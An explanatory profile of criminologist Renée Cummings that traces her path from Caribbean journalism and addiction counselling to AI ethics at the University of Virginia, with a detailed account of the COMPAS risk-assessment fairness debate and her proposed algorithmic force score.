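# Renée Cummings: Her Career from Criminology to AI Ethics at the University of Virginia

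## Training, journalism and crime prevention work before AI

Renée Cummings is a criminologist and former journalist from Trinidad and Tobago who now works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially in policing and the courts. She joined the University of Virginia (UVA) School of Data Science in 2020 as its first data activist in residence, according to UVA Today's *A Closer Look at Artificial Intelligence-Inspired Policing Technologies*. The post involves public advocacy, research and teaching on the social effects of data. Her degrees are all in non-technical subjects, and she came to AI through work in newsrooms, an addiction treatment programme and police training.

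Brookings, the Washington think tank where she is a nonresident senior fellow, describes her as a criminologist, criminal psychologist and therapeutic jurisprudence specialist. Criminology is the study of why crime happens, how it is distributed and what reduces it. Criminal psychology focuses on the individual offender's motives, thinking and behaviour at the scene. Therapeutic jurisprudence is an approach to law that focuses on how legal rules and courts affect people's wellbeing, and uses them to support treatment. The usual example is the drug court, where a judge supervises a defendant's addiction treatment as an alternative to prison.

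### Journalism and broadcasting

The fullest account of her media career is *Renee Cummings*, an undated interview on a Trinidadian blog. She said she joined the Trinidad Express as a reporter at 18 and wrote its Action Line column, where she took up consumers' complaints and disputes. Two years later she moved to a new television station, CCN TV6, as a reporter and producer, and then became, in her words, "the Caribbean's first female sports anchor". TV6 launched in 1991, according to *Broadcast Television*, a page by its parent company, One Caribbean Media, so she probably started at the Express around 1989.

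The claim to have been first is hard to confirm. A T&T Guardian profile, apparently from June 2025, makes a broader claim, that she was the first female sportscaster in both Trinidad and Tobago and the Caribbean. Neither account gives a date, a programme or any record from the time. A T&T Guardian column for International Women's Day named Donna Symmonds of Barbados as the first West Indian woman to work as an international cricket commentator, in 1988, three years before TV6 existed. "Sportscaster" normally covers both match commentary and studio sports news, so the Caribbean claim looks wrong, though Cummings may still have been the first woman in the region to present sports news in a studio. The column doesn't contradict the narrower claim, for Trinidad and Tobago alone.

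After moving to New York, she worked at the radio stations WBLS and WLIB, and at WABC TV as a producer of *Turning Point*, a programme that Diane Sawyer hosted. The blogger also said that she had written for the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and National Geographic, secured an exclusive interview with Maya Angelou, and received recognition from the National Association of Black Journalists, but gave no dates for these.

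Cummings's careers overlapped, although in later interviews she describes them as a sequence. On the podcast Pondering AI, for instance, she said she was a journalist, then a therapist, then a criminologist. The blogger credited her with 22 years in the media. Counting from about 1989, that dates the interview to around 2011, some five years after she finished her criminal justice degree. She had spent the previous 18 months producing and hosting morning shows on three Trinidadian channels, and was also teaching a workshop on managing the media at a Trinidadian business school. Columbia University's *Renee Cummings*, a biography from its community scholars programme, also lists crisis communication and litigation PR (handling publicity around lawsuits) in her background.

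### From addiction treatment to John Jay College

Between journalism and criminology, Cummings worked in marketing and fashion, which she mentioned in an earlier interview on Pondering AI without naming employers or dates. While doing that work, she took a joint master's degree in substance abuse therapy and education, with a focus on rehabilitation. She then worked with people who were receiving treatment instead of a prison sentence. On another podcast, Partnering Leadership, she said this job was at a therapeutic community in New York City, a programme in which people recover from addiction as a group and both peers and staff enforce the rules.

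She said all of her clients there had a criminal history. She wanted to know how crime and substance abuse were related, and whether the justice system treated people with addictions fairly. She went to John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York to study those questions, and graduated in 2006.

A class on gangs and the community, taught by the sociologist David Brotherton, had the largest effect on Cummings. She recalled in John Jay College's *Alumna Renée Cummings ’06 Advances Social Justice* that on the first day Brotherton "flipped the script on everything we thought we knew about gangs". The class taught her about "the role of the community in gangs and gangs in the community". On this view, gangs are a product of a neighbourhood and part of its life, so reducing gang violence requires work on the neighbourhood as well as the police removing offenders. Cummings said she came to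 learn about the criminal justice system and left as an advocate for social justice. Her later comments on crime in Trinidad rely heavily on this view of gangs and community.

Accounts of her qualifications agree on the main degrees and differ on the rest.

| Account | Undergraduate | Counselling and rehabilitation | Criminal justice and terrorism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings | BA, Hunter College, in political science, philosophy, media studies and creative writing | MS, Hunter College, in rehabilitation science and substance abuse counseling | MA in criminal justice, John Jay College |
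| John Jay College | Bachelor's degree, Hunter College | Master's degree, Hunter College | MA in criminal justice, with a graduate certificate in terrorism studies |
| *Renee Cummings* | BA in politics, philosophy and media studies, with a minor in creative writing | An MS and a separate MSEd | An MA in criminal justice and an MA in terrorism studies |
| Pondering AI | Not mentioned | One joint master's degree | A "master's certificate" in terrorism studies |
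| Partnering Leadership | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A master's degree in terrorism studies |

John Jay College awarded Cummings's terrorism studies qualification, so its description of it as a certificate is the most reliable. Brookings lists one master's degree in counselling and education, and the blogger probably counted two because it was a joint degree. No account lists a degree in psychology, though Cummings said on Partnering Leadership that she had looked at forensic psychology while at John Jay, and her counselling degree is in a related field.

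Accounts also differ on when she came to the United States. She told John Jay College that she arrived at 23, which by the TV6 dates would be about 1994. According to the T&T Guardian profile, she was "raised primarily in Manhattan" after early years in Trinidad, Mexico, Canada and Spain, but it also lists a primary school and two secondary schools in Trinidad. A childhood mostly in Trinidad, with periods abroad as the daughter of a diplomat and a professional footballer, fits nearly everything else, including her first job at a Port of Spain newspaper at 18. The Manhattan claim is probably a mistake or a loose description of her adult life.

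### Police training and Criminal Justice Intelligence Inc.

After John Jay, Cummings became a consultant and trained police officers, magistrates and other justice officials. She told the college that she specialised in homicide investigation and aimed to reduce homicides and gun and gang violence. On Pondering AI, she also named crimes against children as a specialism. *Renée Cummings on AI Ethics and Racism* (Danaylov, 2020) includes a biography that lists more of her work, including training in the use of force and in implicit bias (prejudice that people hold without noticing it), and evaluating officers' performance.

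Accounts differ on how long she did this. John Jay College said it was a decade. Cummings said after her appointment at Virginia that she had worked with the police for about 15 years, which would mean she started around the year she graduated.

She also founded a firm, Criminal Justice Intelligence Inc. It works with Caribbean governments to strengthen crime prevention and add new technologies to existing strategies, according to *Algorithmic Force* (2021), a University of Virginia School of Data Science announcement for one of her talks. Neither the announcement nor Danaylov's biography lists a client, contract date or result. Some of their phrasing is nearly identical, including a reference to systems that "interlink to reduce vulnerabilities", so the two texts very likely come from the same source and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

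The effect of her consulting is therefore unknown. Judging it would require knowing which forces she trained and when, and comparing their homicide or detection figures before and after with those of similar forces that had no such training. None of these accounts includes such an evaluation. Her best-documented engagement is her 2018 work for Trinidad and Tobago's National Crime Prevention Programme, which local reporters covered.

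### How she reasoned about crime in Trinidad and Tobago

Her press interviews are better evidence of how she thinks, since they predate her AI career and contain arguments. In the earliest, from October 2011, the T&T Guardian asked her whether the country's state of emergency had been necessary. The government had declared it on August 21, to last until December.

Cummings said crackdowns are popular because people can see the police acting, and that they may quickly bring down the homicide rate for a while. But she argued that the emergency produces an "artificial state of reduced fear", and that the conditions that led to the violence remain once the government lifts it. "You can't force a crime rate down", she said. She referred to research on such crackdowns but did not name any.

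Cummings argued that preventing crime starts with deterrence, which requires punishment that is "certain, swift and severe". This is consistent with her criticism of the emergency, since extra police powers on the street do not speed up trials. But she thought deterrence was insufficient unless people also had their own reasons to obey the law. She looked for the sources of violence in the home, then in schools, then in segregated poverty and unemployment. She asked whether high-crime areas are "more criminal" or "simply exposed to more criminogenic structural conditions", meaning conditions that produce crime. She therefore favoured work within neighbourhoods to help at-risk families and to give residents the trust and skills to prevent violence themselves.

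She also welcomed a pilot drug court and defined therapeutic jurisprudence as "using the law as a therapeutic agent of change". She expected such courts to reduce recidivism, meaning reoffending after an earlier arrest or sentence, but only if officials ran them well and on a clinical model. Her support for this model links her views on crime to her years as a therapist.

By 2018 she was a trainer for the National Crime Prevention Programme, a joint effort by government and non-governmental organisations to get communities to address the causes of crime. She explained in Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Tobago to get jump start on national crime prevention programme* that it would begin in Tobago, Chaguanas and Diego Martin. Tobago would get a head start because its homicides had risen from one a year to seven, though with numbers this small, a single bad year could account for much of the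 rise. Local experts were to design the island's programme. Cummings, a former journalist, was there to brief reporters, and she also asked them to show fewer dead bodies and run more stories about residents who prevent violence.

In September that year, at one of the programme's public meetings in San Fernando, a girl in the audience proposed curfews. Cummings replied that mandatory curfews could be counterproductive, because lifting them might give a false picture of whether crime had fallen. She had made the same argument in 2011, and 103FM's *Criminologist* reported that she was still criticising reliance on states of emergency in 2026. At the San Fernando meeting, which Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Criminologist backs CoP* covered, she also acknowledged that public trust in the police had eroded, but asked for time for the new commissioner, Gary Griffith, to try new strategies.

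Her most detailed diagnosis appeared in Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Murder*, apparently from late April 2019, when the year's murder toll stood at 167. By her figures, the average detection rate for murder from 2006 to 2016 was 19 per cent, meaning that police counted that share of murders as solved, typically because they had identified and charged a suspect. She put the average number of murders at over 300 a year, so more than 240 would have gone unsolved in a typical year. The share that led to punishment would have been lower, because charges do not always end in convictions. Newsday attributed the statistics to Cummings and did not explain how she had calculated them.

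If they are roughly right, the certainty of punishment she had asked for in 2011 was almost entirely missing. She also described an effect she called legal cynicism. People who expect nothing from the police and courts may settle scores themselves, and each act of revenge gives someone else a reason to retaliate. She called the courts and the Forensic Science Centre understaffed, underfunded and "unscientific".

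Cummings argued that part of the problem was "linkage blindness", an investigator's failure to see that separate crimes belong to one series. Investigators can connect cases by looking at who the victims were, where the crimes happened, the offender's method, the autopsy findings, and the offender's "signature", behaviour that recurs although the crime does not require it. For example, detectives in one district might have a description of a car but no motive for a shooting, while detectives in another have a motive for a different shooting but no witness. Each investigation stalls on its own, but if someone notices that the victims belonged to the same circle and that the killer used the same method, combining the files may produce a workable case. She also warned officers against dropping a murder because they had labelled it gang-related, a label that would hide this sort of connection.

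*Gang-related homicide and police corruption in Trinidad and Tobago*, an evidence review on the website of the British police inspectorate, supports some of this. It describes an overwhelmed and under-resourced justice system that has failed to deter violence or hold offenders accountable. Linkage blindness is a more specific charge, and Cummings gave Newsday no example of a crime series that detectives had missed.

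Cummings attributed Tobago's lower murder numbers partly to strong local ties, through which neighbours keep one another in check, and partly to its small population. In parts of the country without reliable policing, however, gang leaders exert informal control and pass as community leaders, according to the review. Strengthening local control there could strengthen the gangs unless the police become dependable at the same time.

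Cummings told Newsday that the police service should bring in experts on reducing homicide. She offered this kind of help as a consultant, so she had an interest in the recommendation. Griffith planned to use British and American police to reshape the force along the lines of London's Metropolitan Police and the New York Police Department. Cummings saw value in learning from foreign agencies but wanted local talent and locally designed solutions. She thought New York's police had changed because lawsuits forced them to, and that the model worth copying was one of "accountability, transparency, legitimacy and procedural justice".

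## How risk assessment tools led her to AI ethics

Cummings first noticed AI while she was advising police forces on violent crime. She told John Jay College that the phrases "algorithmic decision-making system" and "artificial intelligence" kept appearing in the reports and research studies she read. These systems were risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Officials use them in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

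She said on Pondering AI that she wanted to know what data the tools used, who was building them and what the builders were basing them on. She also thought the tools were "frustrating due process", the right to fair procedure, which includes being able to know and contest the evidence behind a decision.

### From questionnaire to decision

The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by a company then called Northpointe and now Equivant. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) investigated it for the American newsroom ProPublica in *Machine Bias*. COMPAS starts from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the answers to the rest come from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the factors included education and whether the defendant had a job, but it kept the calculation secret as proprietary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi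 (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest something close to a weighted sum, in which each factor adds to or subtracts from the total.

The software turns the result into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, judges mainly use the score when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Somebody has to choose where "low" ends, and that choice can't be determined by statistics. Lowering the cut-off catches more people who go on to reoffend, but it also flags more people who would not have.

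Past policing affects the score because developers have no direct measure of crime and usually have to use arrests or convictions. Suppose two men each commit ten minor offences, and police catch one in five offences in the first man's heavily patrolled neighbourhood but one in ten in the second man's. The first man has two arrests and the second has one, so the first gets the higher score. If both carry on as before, the first is also more likely to be arrested again, so his higher score will look correct when the tool is checked against arrest records. Cummings said on Pondering AI that much of the data comes from "overpolicing already overpoliced communities".

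### ProPublica's study and Northpointe's reply

Cummings often cites ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the study's method. The journalists obtained scores for all 18,610 people Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and about 4 per cent of matches in a test sample were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

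COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but it made different kinds of mistakes for each group.

| ProPublica's sample | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
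| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case against the tool on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk.

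Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rows to look at. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2018), the company argued that a tool is fair if people with the same rating reoffend at similar rates, whatever their race. The last two rows show that the tool roughly met this standard.

Both sides can be right because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending, or "base rates". In a hypothetical example, a tool rates two groups of 300 people. In each group, 60 per cent of those rated high and 30 per cent of those rated low go on to reoffend.

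| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high | 200, of whom 120 reoffend | 100, of whom 60 reoffend |
| Rated low | 100, of whom 30 reoffend | 200, of whom 60 reoffend |
| Base rate | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Rated high, among those who do not reoffend | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Rated low, among those who reoffend | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

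People with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the ratings pass Northpointe's test. But people in Group A who never reoffend are more than twice as likely to have a high rating as those in Group B, which is ProPublica's complaint.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is a general problem. The quantities obey a fixed relation:

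false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate and PPV is the share of people rated high who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low. If an imperfect tool has the same PPV for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups.

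The dispute was mostly about which kind of fairness matters more. Northpointe's test suits a judge who wants to know what a score means, while ProPublica's is closer to the concern of a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being mislabeled.

### What later research found

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied the two-year cut-off and kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The base rates and predictive values in the first table are therefore too high. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

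The meaning of the gap in error rates is more contested. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that error rates will differ whenever two groups have different distributions of risk, which makes them a poor test of bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a popular interpretation that the gap is just a by-product of different rearrest rates, and perhaps unimportant. That interpretation is reassuring only if arrests reflect offending equally well in both groups, an assumption Cummings rejects.

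Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject it too. They reanalysed ProPublica's data with methods meant to isolate the effect of race, such as matching Black defendants with otherwise similar people. Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, and common prediction models trained on the data widened the gap. They also argue that making a tool fairer needn't make it worse at predicting crime, since the accuracy it loses is in predicting arrests. Their causal claim is less secure than they suggest, because it requires the data to record every relevant difference between the people compared, and ProPublica had obtained the scores but not the questionnaire answers behind them.

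Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk assessment tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Those scores make the tools useful but far from reliable for any one person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them.

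Judges are also a weak benchmark. In one simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while reducing racial disparities. Another study, however, found that a widely used pretrial tool was harsher than the judges. The evidence doesn't support a general verdict for or against the tools, and much depends on which tool a court uses and how.

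### Use in 2025 and 2026

California's corrections department still uses COMPAS, as it has for at least a decade, and in 2026 the state listed it among six "high-risk" automated systems in its agencies, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). According to Hoodline (2026), the department says it uses the scores to plan rehabilitation and parole supervision.

Michigan planned to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the nonprofit Recidiviz to estimate prisoners' risk of violence and help set their security level. The state expects predictions to become about 30 per cent more accurate but hasn't said how it got that figure, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув'язнених* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on the American site Futurism. The same report describes a blind 70-year-old in Louisiana who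 used a wheelchair and had no disciplinary record. A risk tool rated him a moderate risk, which automatically made him ineligible for parole. The finding that judges often override scores doesn't apply to a case like his, because the rule didn't let anyone override the result.

Virginia, where Cummings now teaches, has passed a law against such automatic decisions. Under the Code of Virginia (2025), a judicial officer or other responsible person must make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and the use of an AI tool's prediction can be challenged in any way the law permits. The JCR (2025) reported that the bill passed unanimously and took effect on July 1, 2025. Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, gave reasons similar to hers, telling WVTF that such tools often "have biases and lack of transparency" (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). But this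 section of the code doesn't require vendors to disclose their formulas, so a defendant could object to a score without learning how the software produced it.

Other bodies are writing guidance for agencies that want to use AI. A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a decision framework in March 2026. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) describes the worked examples the task force added in September, one of them on classification tools in state prisons. The Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns against mass incarceration, wants agencies to disclose their use of AI and make a named body of people accountable for it, according to *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* (Bryant, 2026).

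### Criminal justice as the "conscience of AI"

Cummings's central claim, from her first interview on Pondering AI, is that "the conscience of AI should be criminal justice", because AI was already making decisions in the field that could change the course of a life. She expanded on this when she returned to Pondering AI in 2026, saying that criminal justice had encountered a "black box" whose code nobody could see, and a clash between defendants' civil rights and companies' trade secrets. She also said that being able to face one's accuser is a basic principle of criminal justice, and now "that accuser was an algorithm".

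Her strongest argument is about secrecy, and it holds even if a tool is accurate. A defendant who can't see the inputs and weights can't point out that the software counted an old charge twice, or that a factor makes no sense in their case. The modest remedy she proposed to John Jay College is that each system should report "why the decision was made" and which variables it used.

Her point about the accuser makes more sense as a due process argument about the chance to answer evidence than as a claim about the right to confront witnesses. In American law, that right applies mainly at trial, while officials use risk scores before trial, at bail, or after it, at sentencing and parole.

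She also tends to talk about risk tools as if they were all secret. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) agrees that COMPAS was not transparent, but says that most criminal justice risk tools are transparent and that courts should use only those. It adds that nobody can inspect judges' reasoning either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that most deployed tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, so publishing their formulas should be technically easy.

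Cummings makes broader claims about bias than ProPublica's figures support. She said in 2026 that the algorithms were "overestimating the risks of Black and Brown defendants", and of poor white defendants too. COMPAS scores matched actual rearrests about equally well for Black and white defendants, so her claim about Black defendants depends on her view that arrest data exaggerate their reoffending. The evidence on Hispanic defendants conflicts. ProPublica found them less likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that their scores were 5 to 9 per cent higher than everyone else's. ProPublica's models did not include income, so they don't support the claim about poor white defendants.

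In *Data Ethicist Renée Cummings Finds Global Audience Promoting Ethical AI*, an early 2023 profile from the UVA School of Data Science, Cummings cites ProPublica as finding that the software used historical data in which Black Americans were overrepresented. ProPublica's study compared the software's scores with later arrests and did not examine the data behind the software. Her summary of the problem in the profile, "automating the status quo", better describes the argument about arrest data.

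### What she wants from AI in policing

Cummings said on Pondering AI in 2021 that "AI has a major role to play" in criminal justice, because large amounts of data have always helped with crime prevention. But she complained that the data are biased, regulation is thin and officers lack training. She warned that AI could become "a very deadly tool" in the hands of a "cavalier police agency". This concern with how police use technology led to her later work at Virginia on an algorithmic force score.

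She asked for public oversight and for reviews based on both risk and rights. In a risk-based review, reviewers look for ways a system could go wrong and try to reduce them, for example by correcting biased data. A rights-based review starts with what is owed to the people the system affects, such as an explanation and someone who is accountable. The difference matters because a tool like COMPAS could pass a test of statistical accuracy and still leave a defendant unable to contest a score. She also wanted companies to have designers and others argue a product through before building it, which she called "intellectual confrontation". She did not say what error rate would be acceptable, or who should have the power to stop a police force from using a tool.

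By 2026 she sounded less hopeful about AI in policing. She told the Pondering AI podcast that it had "overpromised and under-delivered", producing little beyond facial recognition and licence plate readers. She was more interested in what she calls immersive justice, which uses AI to prepare long-term prisoners for a world that has changed while they were inside. That idea is closer to her early work in rehabilitation than to her work with the police.

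### Her move into the field, about 2016 to 2020

In the 2026 interview, Cummings said she came into AI "about 10 years ago", which suggests she started around 2016, and she placed ProPublica's investigation after her own start. A podcast listing dates her first interview, Pondering AI's *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings* (2021), to April 28, 2021. In it she said she had been speaking internationally on AI ethics for "probably" two years, so since about 2019. The two accounts are consistent if she spent a few years reading about the tools before speaking about them in public. Her Trinidadian press interviews from 2018 and 2019 were still about homicide and crime prevention, so 2016 is best taken as the start of her interest and 2019 as the start of her public work.

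By mid-2020 she had a firm and a university affiliation in AI ethics. Danaylov introduced her as the founder of Urban AI, LLC when he posted an interview with her on his Singularity podcast on July 10, 2020. He had invited her because of the Black Lives Matter protests and the evidence of racial bias in technology. They discussed predictive policing, insurance and banking algorithms, AI in addiction treatment, and how women of colour could enter the field.

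Little is on record about what Urban AI did. DataEthics4All's 2021 biography *Renée Cummings* and Experian's undated interview page *Steps for Combatting Racism & Bias in Artificial Intelligence* both call Cummings its founder and CEO, but neither gives a founding date or names a client.

Her time in Columbia University's community scholars programme is better documented. The programme's page, *Renee Cummings*, describes a project on how AI affects criminal justice, communities of colour and people in prison, with a book and a documentary planned. It lists a lecture on June 18, 2020, about protesting police brutality during the pandemic, so she probably held the post by then. Her instructor biography on Coursera, which names no course, also lists her as a Columbia community scholar. It doesn't mention the University of Virginia, so it probably dates from before her appointment there in October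 2020.

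## Research and teaching at the University of Virginia

In the summer of 2020, the University of Virginia's School of Data Science advertised for an activist in residence. Cummings had been speaking publicly about AI ethics for about a year. UVA had founded the school, its twelfth, in 2019, and the school had just won approval for an undergraduate minor. A UVA job notice, *Postdoctoral Research Associate, School of Data Science*, calls the school the first of its kind in the nation.

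### The residency

The UVA School of Data Science's page for applicants, *University of Virginia School of Data Science Activist in Residence*, sets out the terms of the residency. Candidates needed a bachelor's degree and eight years' experience, which could include unpaid work and informal study. They had to submit a written proposal explaining how they would work with the school, especially its students. The school would pay costs such as buying data sets. The post lasted a year, with a possible second year if the project's progress and impact justified it. Because of the pandemic, the resident could work remotely.

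The search committee began reviewing applications on July 27. Cummings told Pondering AI in 2021 that she had applied for the position and was "very lucky to receive it". A timeline from the UVA School of Data Science (2021) dates her hire to October 2020. UVA's accounts of her appointment don't describe the project she proposed. By spring 2021, she was working on police use of big data, mass surveillance technologies, and how to balance privacy against community security.

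The UVA School of Data Science also sought donations to help it "fight social injustice". Its fundraising sheet, *Fighting Social Injustice with Data Science*, lists support for a data activist in residence alongside faculty hiring, in a category that needed $100,000 or more. The school later advertised a similar position for 2023–24 with UVA's Karsh Institute of Democracy, a fellowship in data and democracy open to activists, journalists, policymakers and artists, according to a notice on the website of 4S, a scholarly society for science and technology studies.

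### Data activism, data justice and data trauma

Cummings uses these three terms often and rather loosely. She defined the first, data activism, in a talk to UVA alumni reported in the UVA School of Data Science's *Navigating AI Ethics and Data Activism with Renée Cummings*. She said it is "about challenging the status quo" and advocating for change. Her example was facial recognition. The researcher Joy Buolamwini found that commercial systems recognised light-skinned men well but did badly on women and people of colour, because the companies had trained them mostly on pictures of white men. Cummings had told Pondering AI that failures like this brought in ethicists and data activists, who then began examining other technologies. In this example, the activism consisted of an outsider testing a company's product and publishing the results.

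She also wants ordinary people to be data activists. Few of them could run such a test, but they can question a data set. In Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law* (2021), she listed questions to ask about police data, including who collected it and why, who classified it, and what happened to the communities it affects. The answers can change how the data should be interpreted, since arrest records partly reflect where police patrol.

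Data justice, as Cummings uses the term, concerns who data includes and who controls it. *Democratizing Data Science*, a UVA School of Data Science report on a Martin Luther King Day event apparently held in January 2022, describes a case from Charlottesville. A group called Residents for Respectful Research had set up a board to review studies by UVA staff and students in public housing, so that residents could understand the research, influence it and benefit from it. Correcting a biased data set afterwards would not achieve this. The case fits Cummings's argument, but the board was not her project. The other speaker, former mayor Nikuyah Walker, was the event's main advocate of such control. She recalled that the Harlem Children's Zone, a New York nonprofit, had similarly restricted researchers from Columbia University.

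Data trauma has two meanings in her interviews. The first is harm that passes from one generation to the next through records. She told the Carnegie Council that data can carry "intergenerational trauma and pain", but gave no example. One possible example is COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that ProPublica investigated, whose questionnaire asks defendants whether a parent was ever sent to jail or prison. If police over-arrested the parents, the child's assessment partly reflects that. Disadvantage could plausibly persist this way, but she did not offer the evidence about people's mental health needed to call it trauma in the clinical sense.

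The second meaning of data trauma is more literal. In her 2026 interview with Pondering AI, Cummings connected the term with workers who risk their mental health sifting through toxic material for AI companies. Companies could reduce this harm with shorter shifts or counselling, but these measures would do nothing about old arrest records, so it would help if she separated the two meanings.

### The algorithmic force score

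Her best-documented research project as data activist in residence was a measure of how police technologies affect the public. UVA Today quotes her complaint that police, national security and defence agencies spend heavily on surveillance tools "with little oversight as to their impact" on communities and privacy. In Wilmington, North Carolina, for example, ShotSpotter technology detects and locates gunshots. The software also recommends a "next best action" to patrol officers, based on their location, past crime records, the time of day, and housing and population density. Residents might notice more patrol cars on their street without knowing that software had suggested sending them.

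Sarah Adams and Claire Setser, students in the school's online master's programme, chose the project at the beginning of 2021 as their capstone, the applied work that every student has to complete with a sponsor. The degree is part-time, takes 20 months and is designed for working professionals, according to UVA School of Data Science's *MSDS Online Capstones Utilize Data Science for Good*. Adams said she wanted to support police accountability after the death of George Floyd less than a year earlier. Setser said that citizens have a right to understand the technologies police use on them, but that the information "is not readily available".

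Cummings said the two students "went through massive amounts of existing data to create an algorithm force model". UVA Today does not report which data they used, what went into the model, or whether it had scored any real police agency. The score was eventually to be part of an app that tracks the technologies agencies use "by force and zip code". "Force" probably means the police force, but it could also mean the amount of algorithmic force.

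The model next had to be fine-tuned and tested, and Cummings hoped to involve people in Charlottesville. In September 2021 she gave an online talk at Virginia State University on algorithmic force and public oversight tools. At the time of the Martin Luther King Day event, she planned to launch the tool in March, apparently March 2022. In the UVA School of Data Science's *Data Justice Academy Cohort Completes Summer Program with Poster Presentation*, Carlos Gonzalez Alvarez, an undergraduate from Bates College, described working with her on a phone app or web search that would let people look up their own police department's technologies. This was probably in the summer of 2021 or 2022, since Cummings was still data activist in residence. If it was 2022, the team was still working on the lookup after the planned launch date.

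Web searches turn up no paper, code, written method or released app for the score, so outsiders can't judge the score itself, only what a score of this kind would need to be valid. The project may still have succeeded, since a capstone can end with a presentation and an unpublished prototype, and the team may have released the tool under another name or only to local partners.

It would first need a definition of force. In policing, the word normally refers to physical compulsion, and a licence plate reader does not touch anyone. Algorithmic force could mean how many people a technology watches, how often it leads to a stop or an arrest, or how often it is wrong. A technology can score high on one of these measures and low on another. One city might record every passing car and rarely act on the records, while another might use facial recognition a few dozen times a year and make an arrest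 most times.

The designers would then have to decide how much weight to give each of these. Suppose they rate two police forces from 0 to 10 on reach (how many people the technologies monitor) and on consequences (how often someone is stopped or arrested as a result), and take a weighted average for each force.

| Invented example | Reach | Consequences | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on consequences |
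| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Force B | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Force A looks worse with equal weights and Force B looks worse with the others, though neither has changed its conduct. Data can't settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on how bad people think it is to be watched compared with being stopped. Cummings's commitment to involving communities suggests choosing the weights by asking the people under surveillance. She would also have to publish them. She had criticised courts for using scores that defendants can't inspect, and a police chief could fairly make the same complaint about hers if she kept the weights secret.

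Deployment data was probably the hardest part in 2021, and it is still patchy. According to the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, Richmond's police had 97 licence plate readers in April 2024 and stored the data for 30 days. That is roughly one reader for every 2,400 residents. A town of 5,000 people with ten readers would have one for every 500, so it matters whether the score counts devices or devices per person. The database had 12,810 entries in July 2025, but an area without markers may be one that nobody has researched, according to its notes, which beSpacific's *Atlas of Surveillance* reproduces. A score that treated those gaps as zeros would favour the most secretive agencies.

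Reporters have filled in some of the gaps in Virginia. Cardinal News' *State of surveillance* (2025) found that 81 of 100 law enforcement agencies in and around the state's southwest and Southside used some form of public-facing surveillance technology. The reporters needed records requests, vendor contracts and a statewide report to establish this. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 420* (2025) also changed the rules on how police agencies report their surveillance technology. The law's definition includes devices and software that capture or analyse location and biometric data, so the reports could give a project like this much better material than Adams and Setser had.

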